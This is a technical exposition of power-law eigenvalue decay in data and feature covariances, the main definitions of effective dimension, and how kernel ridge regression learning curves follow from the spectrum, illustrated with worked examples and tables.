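# Power-law eigenvalue decay in feature covariance and the difficulty of learning from high-dimensional data

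## Covariance, eigenvalues and regression on features

Power-law eigenvalue decay is a pattern in how high-dimensional data vary. A thousand-pixel picture is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a collection of such pictures varies far more along some directions than others. In many datasets, when the directions are sorted by variance, the variance falls roughly as a power of the rank. The same pattern appears in the quantities that a machine-learning model computes from its inputs. The exponent matters because it largely determines how many examples a model needs to learn a given function and how much label errors harm learning. Statisticians worked out much of the theory for kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms. Interest revived once theorists found that sufficiently wide neural networks can behave like kernel methods (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026,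 *Learning between the peaks*).

### Covariance and principal directions

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels from a photograph of a natural scene can be written as a list of 1,024 brightness values. The covariance matrix C of a set of such patches has 1,024 rows and columns. Its entry for pixels p and q is the average product of their brightness values after subtracting each pixel's mean, so the diagonal holds the variance of each pixel. Entries for pairs of nearby pixels are large. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between neighbouring pixels.

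A direction in this space is a pattern of weights w over the pixels, with squared weights that sum to one. Multiplying each pixel in a patch by its weight and adding the results gives one number per patch, and the variance of that number over all patches is wᵀCw. The first principal direction is the pattern with the largest variance, and each later one, up to the 1,024th, has the largest variance among patterns orthogonal to all earlier ones. These patterns are the eigenvectors of C, so C only multiplies each one by a constant. The constants are the eigenvalues σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, and each equals the variance along its direction.

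For natural images, the leading eigenvectors are smooth patterns. Hyvärinen and colleagues found that the first is consistently a broad horizontal edge and that later ones oscillate increasingly fast. These patterns arise because image statistics hardly depend on position. If the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors are sinusoidal waves, and slow waves carry most of the variance because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) reports the same concentration of power at low frequencies in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Far down the list, individual eigenvectors become arbitrary because their eigenvalues are nearly equal. Hyvärinen and colleagues got a different 100th eigenvector from each of ten random samples of patches, although the space spanned by the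 leading eigenvectors is fairly stable.

### Power laws and their look-alikes

The inputs follow a power law when the covariance eigenvalues satisfy σ_j ∝ j^(-α), where j is the rank and α is the input exponent. Then log σ_j = constant − α log j, so a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank is a straight line with slope −α.

Studies of images usually plot variance against the frequency f of the wave. In fifteen patches of a photograph from the Okavango Delta, *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports a decay with exponent −2.0 ± 0.1, and Hyvärinen and colleagues cite more thorough measurements closer to −1.8 or −1.9. A wave in a picture has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, so the number of waves with frequency below f grows as f². The wave at frequency f therefore has rank j ∝ f², and a variance that falls as 1/f² falls as 1/j. Natural images thus have α near 1, or 0.9 to 0.95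 by the more thorough measurements.

That value is close to a boundary between regimes. Inputs are isotropic when α = 0, with equal variance in all directions, weakly anisotropic when α is between 0 and 1, and strongly anisotropic when α exceeds 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the ten leading directions hold 1% of the total variance for α = 0, about 8% for α = 0.5, 39% for α = 1 and 94% for α = 2. As more dimensions are added, this share falls toward zero when α is below 1, but it approaches a positive limit when α is above 1 because the sum of j^(-α) converges.

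Three other patterns resemble a power law at a glance.

Exponential decay, σ_j ∝ e^(-cj), also starts high and drops fast, but it leaves almost nothing in the tail. With c = 0.1, the eigenvalue at rank 1,000 is around 10^(-44), compared with 10^(-3) for a power law with α = 1. Exponential decay appears as a straight line when only the eigenvalue axis is logarithmic, and bends downwards on a log-log plot. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) describes the CIFAR-10 eigenvalues as decaying exponentially, with "a characteristic small head and a long tail", but a long tail fits a power law better. Careful fitting is needed to determine whether measured spectra are strictly power laws.

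In a spiked spectrum, a few large eigenvalues stand above a flat background. The simplest version is a covariance equal to the identity matrix plus one strong direction. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, compared this model with face photographs from CelebA and patches of ImageNet photographs. The eigenvalues of the real images fell roughly as a power law, with no clean break between spikes and background. The variances of individual pixels were all comparable, so the decay is visible only along the principal directions.

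A power-law spectrum is different from heavy-tailed data, in which a single measured quantity takes extreme values unusually often. Ruderman and Bialek plotted the power spectrum of natural scenes on log-log axes, along with a histogram of the output of a small local filter. The histogram was close to exponential over nearly four decades of probability, so extreme outputs were far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Neither property implies the other, and Gaussian data can have any spectrum. Much of the exact theory assumes Gaussian inputs with a power-law covariance, which approximately matches the spectrum of images but underestimates how often extreme values occur.

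### Ridge regression, bias and variance

Suppose each label is y = f*(x) + noise, where f* is the target function and the noise is random with variance s². Linear regression predicts y by a weighted sum w·x. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² + δ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training samples and the ridge δ ≥ 0 penalises large weights. The excess risk is the average of (f̂(x) − f*(x))² over new inputs, with f̂ the learned function. It equals the test error minus s², the floor below which no predictor can go.

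Excess risk has two parts. Imagine repeating the training with many fresh samples. The squared gap between the average prediction and the truth is the bias, and the scatter of the predictions around their own average is the variance. An idealised calculation shows what eigenvalues have to do with it. If the sample happens to reproduce the true covariance exactly, ridge regression treats each principal direction separately and multiplies the true weight w_j by σ_j/(σ_j + δ/n). Direction j then contributes

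σ_j w_j² · [(δ/n)/(σ_j + δ/n)]² to the bias and (s²/n) · [σ_j/(σ_j + δ/n)]² to the variance.

With n = 10,000, δ = 100 and σ_j = 1/j, the eigenvalues reach the dividing level δ/n = 0.01 at rank 100. Ridge regression keeps 91% of the weight at rank 10 and 9% at rank 1,000. Each direction well above the level adds about s²/n to the variance and almost nothing to the bias, while directions well below it lose their signal but add almost no variance. When the dimension is comparable to n or larger, the sample covariance is a poor estimate of the true covariance, and a larger level, the effective regularization ν, replaces δ/n.

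### Kernels as regression on nonlinear features

A straight-line fit cannot express a target such as the product of two pixels. The remedy is to compute nonlinear features ψ(x) first and then run ridge regression on them. A kernel method does this without writing the features down, because the solution requires only the inner products K(x, x') = ψ(x)·ψ(x'). With two inputs, the kernel (x·x')² is the inner product of the features x_1², √2·x_1x_2 and x_2². With 1,000 inputs the same formula stands for 500,500 features at the price of one inner product and one squaring. Kernel ridge regression predicts

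f̂(x) = Σ c_i K(x, x_i), with c = (K + δI)^(-1) y,

where K in the second formula is the n by n table of kernel values between training samples.

The features have a covariance of their own, Σ_ψ = E[ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ] (by convention without subtracting the mean), with eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … and unit eigenvectors ξ_i. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, spell out the link to the kernel. Define φ_i(x) = ψ(x)·ξ_i/√λ_i, the projection on the i-th principal direction, rescaled to mean square one. Then

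E_x'[K(x, x') φ_i(x')] = ψ(x)ᵀ Σ_ψ ξ_i/√λ_i = λ_i φ_i(x).

Averaging φ_i against the kernel thus gives λ_i φ_i, so φ_i is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue λ_i. The kernel therefore has the same eigenvalues as the feature covariance. These eigenvalues depend on the data as well as on the formula for K, so the same kernel has different spectra on photographs and random noise.

Any target that the features can express is a sum f* = Σ v_i φ_i. The term v_i φ_i requires a weight of v_i/√λ_i, which adds a penalty proportional to v_i²/λ_i. For a given v_i, the penalty is therefore larger when λ_i is smaller.

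Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, work through a one-dimensional example with inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The features are the Legendre polynomials, a standard orthogonal family with one polynomial per degree. The mean square of the degree-k polynomial is 1/(2k+1), so the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k, and rescaling the polynomials gives any other exponent. They fitted three target functions without a ridge penalty. With fewer features than samples, the exponent had no effect on the best achievable error, because least squares has a single solution and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight. With more features than samples, infinitely many fits pass through every label, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. In this case the exponent did affect the error, although a wide range of values worked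 well.

### Very wide networks

A neural network's output f(x; θ) is a nonlinear function of its weights θ, but near the initial weights θ_0 it is approximately f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0). This approximation is linear in the weights, so fitting it is linear regression with the gradient ∇f(x; θ_0), which has one entry per weight, as the feature vector. In a very wide network, the approximation stays accurate throughout training because many tiny weight changes add up to a substantial change in the output, so each weight needs to move only a negligible distance. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) makes this precise with a condition that limits how fast the gradient may change over the distance the weights must move to fit the labels. Small-step training on squared error then amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK),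 K(x, x') = ∇f(x; θ_0)·∇f(x'; θ_0). Another kernel for wide networks, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, describes the outputs of the same network at random initialization.

Theorists call this the lazy regime, in contrast to the feature-learning regime, in which the hidden features change substantially. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that even an infinitely wide network can learn features if its output layer is scaled down in proportion to the width. The lazy limit scales it down by only the square root of the width, so the weights don't have to move as far. They also reproduce a small experiment in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and turned towards the three target directions. When it was multiplied by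 30, the weights hardly moved, though the training error still fell.

### The isotropic baseline

The importance of the spectrum is clearest when the eigenvalues do not decay. Suppose the d inputs are independent, each with variance 1/d, and the kernel is (x·x')^m. Its features are products of m inputs. There are about d^m/m! of them, each with an eigenvalue of about m!/d^m, so a total variance of about one is spread evenly across them. For d = 1,000 and m = 2, that gives 500,500 features with eigenvalues near two millionths. The inputs alone don't reveal which few products the target might depend on, and n samples can determine only n combinations of weights. With 50,000 samples, kernel regression recovers on average at most about a tenth of a quadratic target's variance.

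Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a general version for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and any rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one whose value depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a small margin on either side, no method using such a kernel does better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and kernel ridge regression reaches that limit. Learning a degree-m component therefore takes on the order of d^m samples, which is a million for a quadratic in 1,000 dimensions and a billion for a cubic. As n grows, the error stays flat over long stretches and drops near n = d, d², and d³.

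Depth does not help a lazy network here. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that, with the usual Gaussian initialization, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) shows that the same limit holds for a wide range of input distributions, even with noiseless labels. A network can avoid this limit if the inputs vary most in the directions the target depends on, or if it learns its features.

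### Four exponents and their symbols

| Exponent | Power law | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Input exponent α | σ_j ∝ j^(-α) | variances of the raw inputs along principal directions |
| Feature exponent a | λ_i ∝ i^(-a) | variances of the model's features, equal to the kernel eigenvalues |
| Target exponent b | v_i² ∝ i^(-b) | squared coefficients of the target on the eigenfunctions |
| Learning-curve exponent γ | excess risk ∝ n^(-γ) | how fast the error falls with the number of samples |

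Relabeling a set of photographs, so that the task changes from "indoors or outdoors" to "which camera took this", leaves the exponents α and a unchanged. It changes the target exponent b and usually also γ, which is determined by the other exponents, the noise and the ridge.

Many papers call *a* the capacity exponent and use a source exponent *r* in place of *b*. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, state the source condition as a bound on a norm, which in coordinates requires the sum of v_i² λ_i^(-2r) to be finite. If λ_i scales as i^(-a) and v_i² as i^(-b), the terms scale as i^(2ar − b), so the sum converges when b > 1 + 2ar. Papers usually set b to the boundary value, 1 + 2ar.

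Notation varies between papers, especially for α. Wortsman and Loureiro use it for the input exponent and again in their capacity condition. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) uses it for the exponent of a network's feature covariance, and in the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, it is the multiplier on the output. Maillard and Goldt's α is the easiest to misread because it is the exponent of amplitudes. Variances are squared amplitudes, so their α of 0.5 is an input exponent of 1. They also write γ for the ratio of samples to dimensions, while Karkada and colleagues write γ_i for the input eigenvalues. Most authors write λ for the ridge, and some average the squared errors instead of summing them, so their ridge corresponds to δ/n.

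## Effective dimension: the main definitions and where they disagree

The rank of a dataset's covariance matrix, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, is the simplest count of its directions. It is rarely useful, because a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the strongest one, and a little measurement noise raises the rank to the full dimension. An effective dimension gives weak directions less weight. Researchers use several definitions, which can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same power-law spectrum. The definitions apply to both the input eigenvalues σ_j and the feature eigenvalues λ_i, which are the same for linear regression on the raw inputs.

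### Two ratios for the whole spectrum

The ratio of the total variance to the largest eigenvalue is

r_0 = Σσ_j / σ_1.

It answers the question of how many directions, each as strong as the first, would carry all the variance. Its inverse, 1/r_0, is the share of the variance along the first direction. The participation ratio is

R_0 = (Σσ_j)² / Σσ_j².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both ratios equal D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by one.

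R_0 also measures how close to orthogonal two random samples are. If x and x' are independent samples with mean zero, their inner product has mean square Σσ_j², and the mean squared length of a sample is Σσ_j. A typical inner product is therefore about 1/√R_0 times the mean squared length. This matters for kernels such as (x·x')^m, which depend on the inputs only through their inner product.

Since Σσ_j² is at least σ_1² and at most σ_1·Σσ_j, R_0 lies between r_0 and r_0². The two ratios can therefore differ by a factor of almost r_0.

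### Scaling with the number of dimensions

Suppose σ_j ∝ j^(-α) for j up to d. The constant of proportionality cancels, so r_0 is the sum of j^(-α). Comparing the sum with an integral shows that, to leading order in d, r_0 grows as d^(1-α)/(1 − α) when α < 1 and as log d when α = 1. When α > 1, the series converges, so r_0 approaches a constant as d grows.

The numerator of R_0 is the square of the same sum. The denominator is the sum of j^(-2α), which behaves like the first sum with the exponent doubled. It grows as d^(1-2α) when α is below 1/2 and converges when α is above 1/2. Hence:

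- for α below 1/2, R_0 grows as d^(2-2α)/d^(1-2α) = d;
- for α between 1/2 and 1, R_0 grows as d^(2-2α);
- for α above 1, R_0 approaches a constant.

At the boundaries there are logarithms: R_0 is about 4d/log d at α = 1/2 and grows as (log d)² at α = 1.

| Input exponent α | r_0, d = 1,000 | R_0, d = 1,000 | r_0, d = 1,000,000 | R_0, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
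| 0.5 | 62 | 510 | 1,999 | 278,000 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 34 | 14 | 126 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 5.7 |

The thresholds differ because squaring the eigenvalues doubles their exponent. When α is between 1/2 and 1, most of the variance lies in the long tail, but the leading directions dominate the sum of squares. With α = 0.75 and d = 1,000, the ten leading directions hold 20% of the variance and 78% of the sum of squares. Wortsman and Loureiro note that every coordinate contributes to the typical size of x·x' when α is below 1/2, while the first few coordinates determine its order of magnitude when α is above 1/2. For d = 1,000, a typical inner product is 3% of the squared length when α = 0 and 17% when α = 1.

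Natural images have α near 1, close to where the choice of definition matters most. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the R_0 largest eigenvalues typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. For a power law with d = 1,000, this is about right at α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. At α = 1, however, R_0 is 34, and the 34 largest eigenvalues explain only 55%.

Another common measure is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a reassessment of claims that language models give homogeneous answers, notes that this measure responds more strongly to the tail than the participation ratio does. At α = 1 and d = 1,000 it is about 180, more than five times R_0. It is usually called "effective rank", which can cause confusion because, according to *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021), that is the usual name for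 r_0 in statistics.

Measuring R_0 from limited data biases the estimate downward. For a table of P inputs by Q neurons drawn at random from a much larger table, Chun and colleagues find that the inverse of the measured participation ratio is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R_0. With 1,000 inputs, 500 neurons and a true value of 300, the measured value would be about 158. The bias comes from products in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice, and their corrected estimator leaves those products out.

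### The tail beyond rank k

Both ratios depend heavily on the largest eigenvalues. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, removed the k largest and applied the same formulas to the remainder:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

These tail versions instead measure whether the weak directions are numerous and even enough to act together like a ridge penalty. The tail adds an n by n matrix to the matrix of kernel values between the n training samples. Bartlett and colleagues proved, for features with independent components, that when r_k exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of n, all eigenvalues of the added matrix are, with high probability, within a constant factor of each other. The tail then acts much like a number added to every diagonal entry, which is what a ridge penalty does. This is the mechanism behind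 benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly with little increase in its error on new data.

A spectrum can have few effective dimensions as a whole and many in its tail. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a few eigenvalues of 1 and a large number N of "junk" eigenvalues of 1/N. With ten eigenvalues of 1 and N = 100,000, r_0 is 11 and R_0 is 12, but r_10 and R_10 are both 100,000.

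For a power law λ_i = i^(-a) with a > 1, the tail sum beyond k is about k^(1-a)/(a−1), so r_k ≈ k/(a−1) and, similarly, R_k ≈ k(2a−1)/(a−1)². At a = 1.5, the whole spectrum has r_0 = 2.6, but the tail beyond rank 100 has r_100 ≈ 200 and R_100 ≈ 800. Removing the largest eigenvalues of a power law leaves a flatter sequence, and the more are removed, the flatter it gets. With exponential decay λ_i = e^(-i), r_k is 1.6 for every k. The growth of r_k with k therefore distinguishes power-law from exponential decay, even when r_0 is the same.

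### Degrees of freedom at a level ν

The remaining definitions involve a threshold. The degrees of freedom at level ν are

df1(ν) = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + ν) and df2(ν) = Σ [λ_i/(λ_i + ν)]².

Both df1 and df2 count the eigenvalues above ν, with a gradual cutoff. An eigenvalue of 10ν adds 0.91 to df1 and 0.83 to df2. An eigenvalue equal to ν adds 0.5 and 0.25, and an eigenvalue of ν/10 adds 0.09 and 0.008. In the idealised ridge calculation with a perfect sample covariance, where ν = δ/n, each term of df1 is the fraction of the weight along one eigenvector that remains after shrinkage, and the variance summed over all directions is s²·df2(ν)/n.

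Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, uses both "degrees of freedom" and "effective dimensionality" to mean df1. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, argue that df1 and df2 are the only notions of dimension that matter for ridge regression. They divide both sums by the number of directions, so their versions are fractions.

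In practice, df1 can be far smaller than the number of samples. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) fits a Matérn kernel, a standard kernel with adjustable smoothness, to 19,000 samples with 41 input variables. With the ridge chosen by cross-validation, df1 was a few hundred.

A power law gives df1 a simple form. Let λ_i = i^(-a) with a > 1. The eigenvalue reaches ν at rank J = ν^(-1/a). A short proof in *Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel ridge Regression* (2026) splits the sum there. Each of the first J terms is at most 1, so together they contribute at most J. Each later term is at most λ_i/ν, and together these contribute at most

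(1/ν) · J^(1-a)/(a−1) = J/(a−1),

because 1/ν = J^a. The first J terms are also at least 1/2 each. So df1 lies between J/2 and J·a/(a−1), up to rounding, and

df1(ν) ∝ ν^(-1/a).

Bach obtains the constant by replacing the sum with an integral. For a = 2 the constant is π/2. At ν = 0.0001 the threshold rank is 100, so df1 is about 157, and df2 is about 78.

The exponent of df2 is the same. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024), a study of regression on data that earlier models generated, derives this for sums of any fixed power of λ_i/(λ_i + ν). The ratio of df2 to df1 follows from an identity that Atanasov and colleagues use. Differentiating each term of df1 gives

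ν · d(df1)/dν = df2 − df1.

Dividing by df1 turns the left side into the slope of df1 on a log-log plot, which is −1/a for a power law. So df2/df1 approaches 1 − 1/a as ν falls, which is 1/2 for a = 2 and 1/11 for a = 1.1. When the decay is slow, most of df1 comes from small contributions by the many directions with eigenvalues below ν, and squaring nearly eliminates them. The identity also holds for spectra that are not power laws, so 1/(1 − df2/df1) can serve as a local exponent at each ν.

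The condition a > 1 is necessary because at a = 1 the sum defining df1 diverges unless the spectrum is cut off, and df1 then depends on the cutoff. With λ_i = 1/i and ν = 0.01, df1 is about 239 for 1,000 directions and about 920 for a million. *Iterated Lavrentiev regularization under random noise* (2026) finds this dependence in a two-dimensional problem solved on a grid, and concludes that the effective dimension is a property of the discretised problem. Linear regression on the pixels of natural images is close to the a = 1 case.

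### Three spectra with the same participation ratio

The single-number definitions can give the same or similar values for very different spectra. The power law λ_i = i^(-2), continued indefinitely, has R_0 = 2.5 exactly. R_0 is also 2.5 for a spectrum with only three nonzero eigenvalues (1, 0.419 and 0.419) and for a spiked spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.0000581. Their r_0 values are also close, at 1.6, 1.8 and 1.6 respectively. The table gives df1 for each.

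| Level ν | Three directions | Power law, a = 2 | Spike and flat bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 15 | 59 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 | 157 | 3,680 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 | 1,570 | 9,830 |

The curves begin within a factor of three of one another and end thousands apart because r_0 and R_0 describe only the behavior at large ν. At ν = λ_1, each term of df1 is between half of λ_i/λ_1 and λ_i/λ_1, so r_0 equals df1(λ_1) within a factor of two. R_0 is the limit of df1²/df2 as ν becomes very large. Learning with many samples takes place at much smaller ν.

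Without a ridge, and with fewer samples than directions, ν is the solution of df1(ν) = n, where n is the number of samples. With 157 samples, the power-law learner has ν = 0.0001 and recovers at least half the weight in each of the first 100 directions. The learner with the spiked spectrum recovers the spike and about 1.6% of the weight in each bulk direction. For the three-direction spectrum, 157 samples are far more than enough. R_0 and r_0 give no indication of these differences.

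Real spectra can also have similar participation ratios but divide the total quite differently among their components, as *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) found in the gradients of speech language models during fine-tuning.

The full curve is much more informative. Blanchard and Mücke (2016), in *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality*, showed how much of the learning rate it determines, without assuming a power law. Let F(ν) be the number of eigenvalues of at least ν, which is df1 with a sharp cutoff. For a power law with a > 1, the two agree up to a constant factor. Suppose that the target satisfies Σ v_i² λ_i^(-2r) ≤ B², a source condition with r above 1/2. The smallest worst-case excess risk that any method can guarantee over such targets is then of order B²ν^(2r), at the level where

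B²ν^(2r) = s²F(ν)/n.

The left side bounds the signal lost below ν, and the right side is the error from noise in the directions above it. The result covers spectra whose decay rate varies across ranks. Each doubling of the rank must at least halve the eigenvalue but shrink it by no more than some fixed factor, which excludes exponential decay.

*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) uses the df1 curve to measure information. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the information that the data carry about the weights is half the area under the sample's df1 curve, plotted against log ν, to the right of the value of ν set by the noise and the prior. A direction whose eigenvalue is far above that value adds almost exactly one to df1 there, but the information it contributes keeps growing logarithmically with its eigenvalue.

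df1 does not measure where the target lies among the eigenfunctions. Two targets on the same features have the same df1 curve, even if one lies along the leading eigenfunctions and the other lies deep in the tail. Atanasov and colleagues account for the target's position by weighting the terms of the same sums by the target's squared coefficients.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension, also called manifold dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position within the dataset. It is a local property, whereas the spectral definitions describe how the data spread over the whole space. For example, a closed curve with coordinates cos(kt) and sin(kt) for k from 1 to 50, with t uniform between 0 and 2π, has intrinsic dimension 1 because t alone locates every point. But its 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so r_0 and R_0 are both 100.

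Methods such as TwoNN estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Chun and colleagues note that such estimates hardly depend on the sample size but are often very sensitive to noise, and that they cannot measure global dimension. Intrinsic dimension can still affect kernel learning through the eigenvalues. Rizzi and colleagues cite results for Sobolev kernels, whose features favour smooth functions, in which the dimension of the input domain determines the feature exponent a. For data on a curved surface, the dimension of the surface determines a instead.

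## How many directions a sample of a given size can resolve

The degrees of freedom df1(ν) count the eigenvalues above a level ν. In kernel ridge regression, the sample size n and the ridge δ determine that level. It is the effective regularization, the one positive number ν that satisfies

n = df1(ν) + δ/ν, with df1(ν) = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + ν).

Both terms on the right shrink as ν grows, so there is only one solution, and it falls as n rises. The learner then recovers, on average, the fraction

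L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + ν)

of the target's coefficient v_i on the eigenfunction φ_i. The fraction depends on the eigenvalue and on ν, but not on the target.

The equation splits n units of learning, one per sample, into df1(ν) units shared among the directions and δ/ν units used up by the ridge. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) calls L_i the learnability of a direction and proves that, without a ridge, the learned fractions sum to exactly n for every training set and kernel. Raising one eigenvalue can therefore only increase learning in its own direction and reduce it in the others.

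Because the learned fractions sum to at most n, some targets are impractical to learn. One example is the product of d inputs that are each +1 or −1, with d odd. For a rotation-invariant kernel, Simon and colleagues find 2^(d−1) eigenfunctions, including the target, whose learned fractions are at least as large as the target's. The target's learned fraction is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), which is less than 0.1% for 31 inputs and a million samples.

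### A worked power law

Let λ_i = i^(-2), with infinitely many directions, 100 samples and no ridge. For this spectrum, df1(ν) is approximately π/(2√ν) − 1/2. Setting it equal to 100 gives √ν = π/201, so ν is about 2.4 × 10^(-4). The learned fractions are 98% for direction 10, 62% for direction 50, 29% for direction 100 and 9% for direction 200. Over all directions, the fractions sum to 100, with about 64 from the first 100 directions and 36 from later ones.

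For a general exponent a > 1, the integral approximation gives df1(ν) ≈ C·ν^(-1/a) with C = (π/a)/sin(π/a), and so

ν ≈ (C/n)^a.

The effective regularization thus shrinks as n^(-a), at the same rate as the n-th eigenvalue. In this sense, n samples resolve roughly the first n directions. The learner recovers more than half of each direction's coefficient up to rank n/C, which is 0.90n for a = 4, 0.64n for a = 2 and 0.41n for a = 1.5. For a = 1.1 it is only 0.10n, because a long tail of weak directions uses up most of the samples.

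The boundary is also gradual. As a function of log λ_i, the learned fraction is an S-shaped curve centred at log ν, and more samples shift the curve towards smaller eigenvalues without changing its shape. The learned fraction falls from 90% to 10% as the eigenvalue drops 81-fold. This drop spans a ninefold range of ranks for a = 2 (here from about 21 to 192) and a 54-fold range for a = 1.1.

New samples mostly help the partly learned directions, because L_i grows with n at a rate proportional to L_i(1 − L_i). In the example, the 101st sample raises L_i by about 0.5 percentage points at rank 64, where the learner has recovered half the coefficient, but by only 0.05 points at rank 10.

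A ridge raises ν. In the same example, δ = 0.01 raises ν to 4.2 × 10^(-4), and the ridge accounts for 24 of the 100 units. With δ = 1 it accounts for 86 of them, and ν is 0.0116, close to δ/n = 0.01. The idealised calculation with a perfect sample covariance used δ/n in place of ν, so it is accurate when the ridge is large. When δ/n is far below λ_n, ν stays near its ridgeless value.

### Why the equation holds

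A short heuristic argument gives both the fractions and the equation. Let K be the n by n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and let G = (K + δI)^(-1). Let φ_i be the vector of the i-th eigenfunction's values at these inputs, so that K = Σ λ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ. For labels y, the fitted function's coefficient on eigenfunction i is λ_i φ_iᵀ G y. If the target is eigenfunction i and the labels have no noise, then y = φ_i, and the learned fraction is λ_i φ_iᵀ G φ_i.

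These fractions sum over all directions to exactly the trace of KG, which equals n − δ·Tr G. When δ = 0, this gives the rule that the fractions sum to n.

Next, take direction i out of the kernel and call the resulting inverse G_(−i). The standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change turns the learned fraction into

λ_i/(λ_i + 1/q_i), with q_i = φ_iᵀ G_(−i) φ_i.

This step is also exact, but the next one is an approximation. Suppose the values of φ_i at different training inputs behave like random numbers with mean zero and mean square one, unrelated to each other and to G_(−i). Then the cross terms in q_i average out, and q_i is close to the trace of G_(−i). Removing one direction out of many barely changes that trace, so q_i is about Tr G for every i. Define ν = 1/Tr G. The learned fraction becomes λ_i/(λ_i + ν), and the exact sum becomes df1(ν) = n − δ/ν.

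Simon and colleagues use essentially this argument, removing one direction and then fixing the constant with the sum rule. Anyone with the kernel matrix can therefore estimate ν directly, as 1/Tr G, without knowing any eigenfunctions.

### Bias and variance

The excess risk is the sum of two terms:

bias = ν² Σ v_i²/(λ_i + ν)² ÷ (1 − df2/n),

variance = s² · df2/(n − df2),

where df2 = Σ L_i² at the same ν.

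The factor ν/(λ_i + ν) in the bias is 1 − L_i, the fraction of the coefficient v_i that the learner misses. The error from shrinkage is M = Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i².

The denominator comes from scatter. Viewed from direction i, everything the model gets wrong acts like extra noise in the labels. Its mean square is the total test error E, which includes the label noise s². Averaging over n samples reduces it to E/n, and shrinkage multiplies it by L_i². Summed over directions, the scatter adds E·df2/n, so

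E = M + s² + E·df2/n, and hence E = (M + s²)/(1 − df2/n).

Subtracting s² leaves the two terms above. Compared with the idealised calculation, ν replaces δ/n and both terms are multiplied by 1/(1 − df2/n).

"Bias" here means the error that remains with noiseless labels, and "variance" means the error that label noise adds. The idealised calculation used a different definition, based on an average over fresh samples, which would count only M as bias and the rest of the first term as variance, leaving the total unchanged.

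As in the idealised calculation, a direction moves from the bias to the variance as the level, now ν, falls past its eigenvalue.

The factor 1/(1 − df2/n) can be large. Suppose 110 directions have equal eigenvalues and the rest have eigenvalue zero. With 100 samples and no ridge, each L_i is 100/110 and the factor is 11. This is the double descent peak in the error curve, which appears when a spectrum drops sharply just past rank n. A power law has no such drop. Because df2/df1 approaches 1 − 1/a, the ridgeless factor is close to a for any large n. In the example with a = 2 it is 1.99, so label noise adds about s² to the error.

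In the same example, suppose the whole target lies on one eigenfunction with v_i = 1, and the labels are noiseless. The predicted error is 0.001 for direction 10, 0.29 for direction 50, 1.00 for direction 100 and 1.64 for direction 200. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so for directions past the hundredth, fitting the data gives a larger error than ignoring it. When the target lies outside the resolved directions, the model fits the labels with directions that are easier to learn and gives those directions the wrong coefficients.

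Simon and colleagues derive when this starts with the very first samples. It happens for every direction with

λ_i < Σλ_j² / (2(Σλ_j + δ)).

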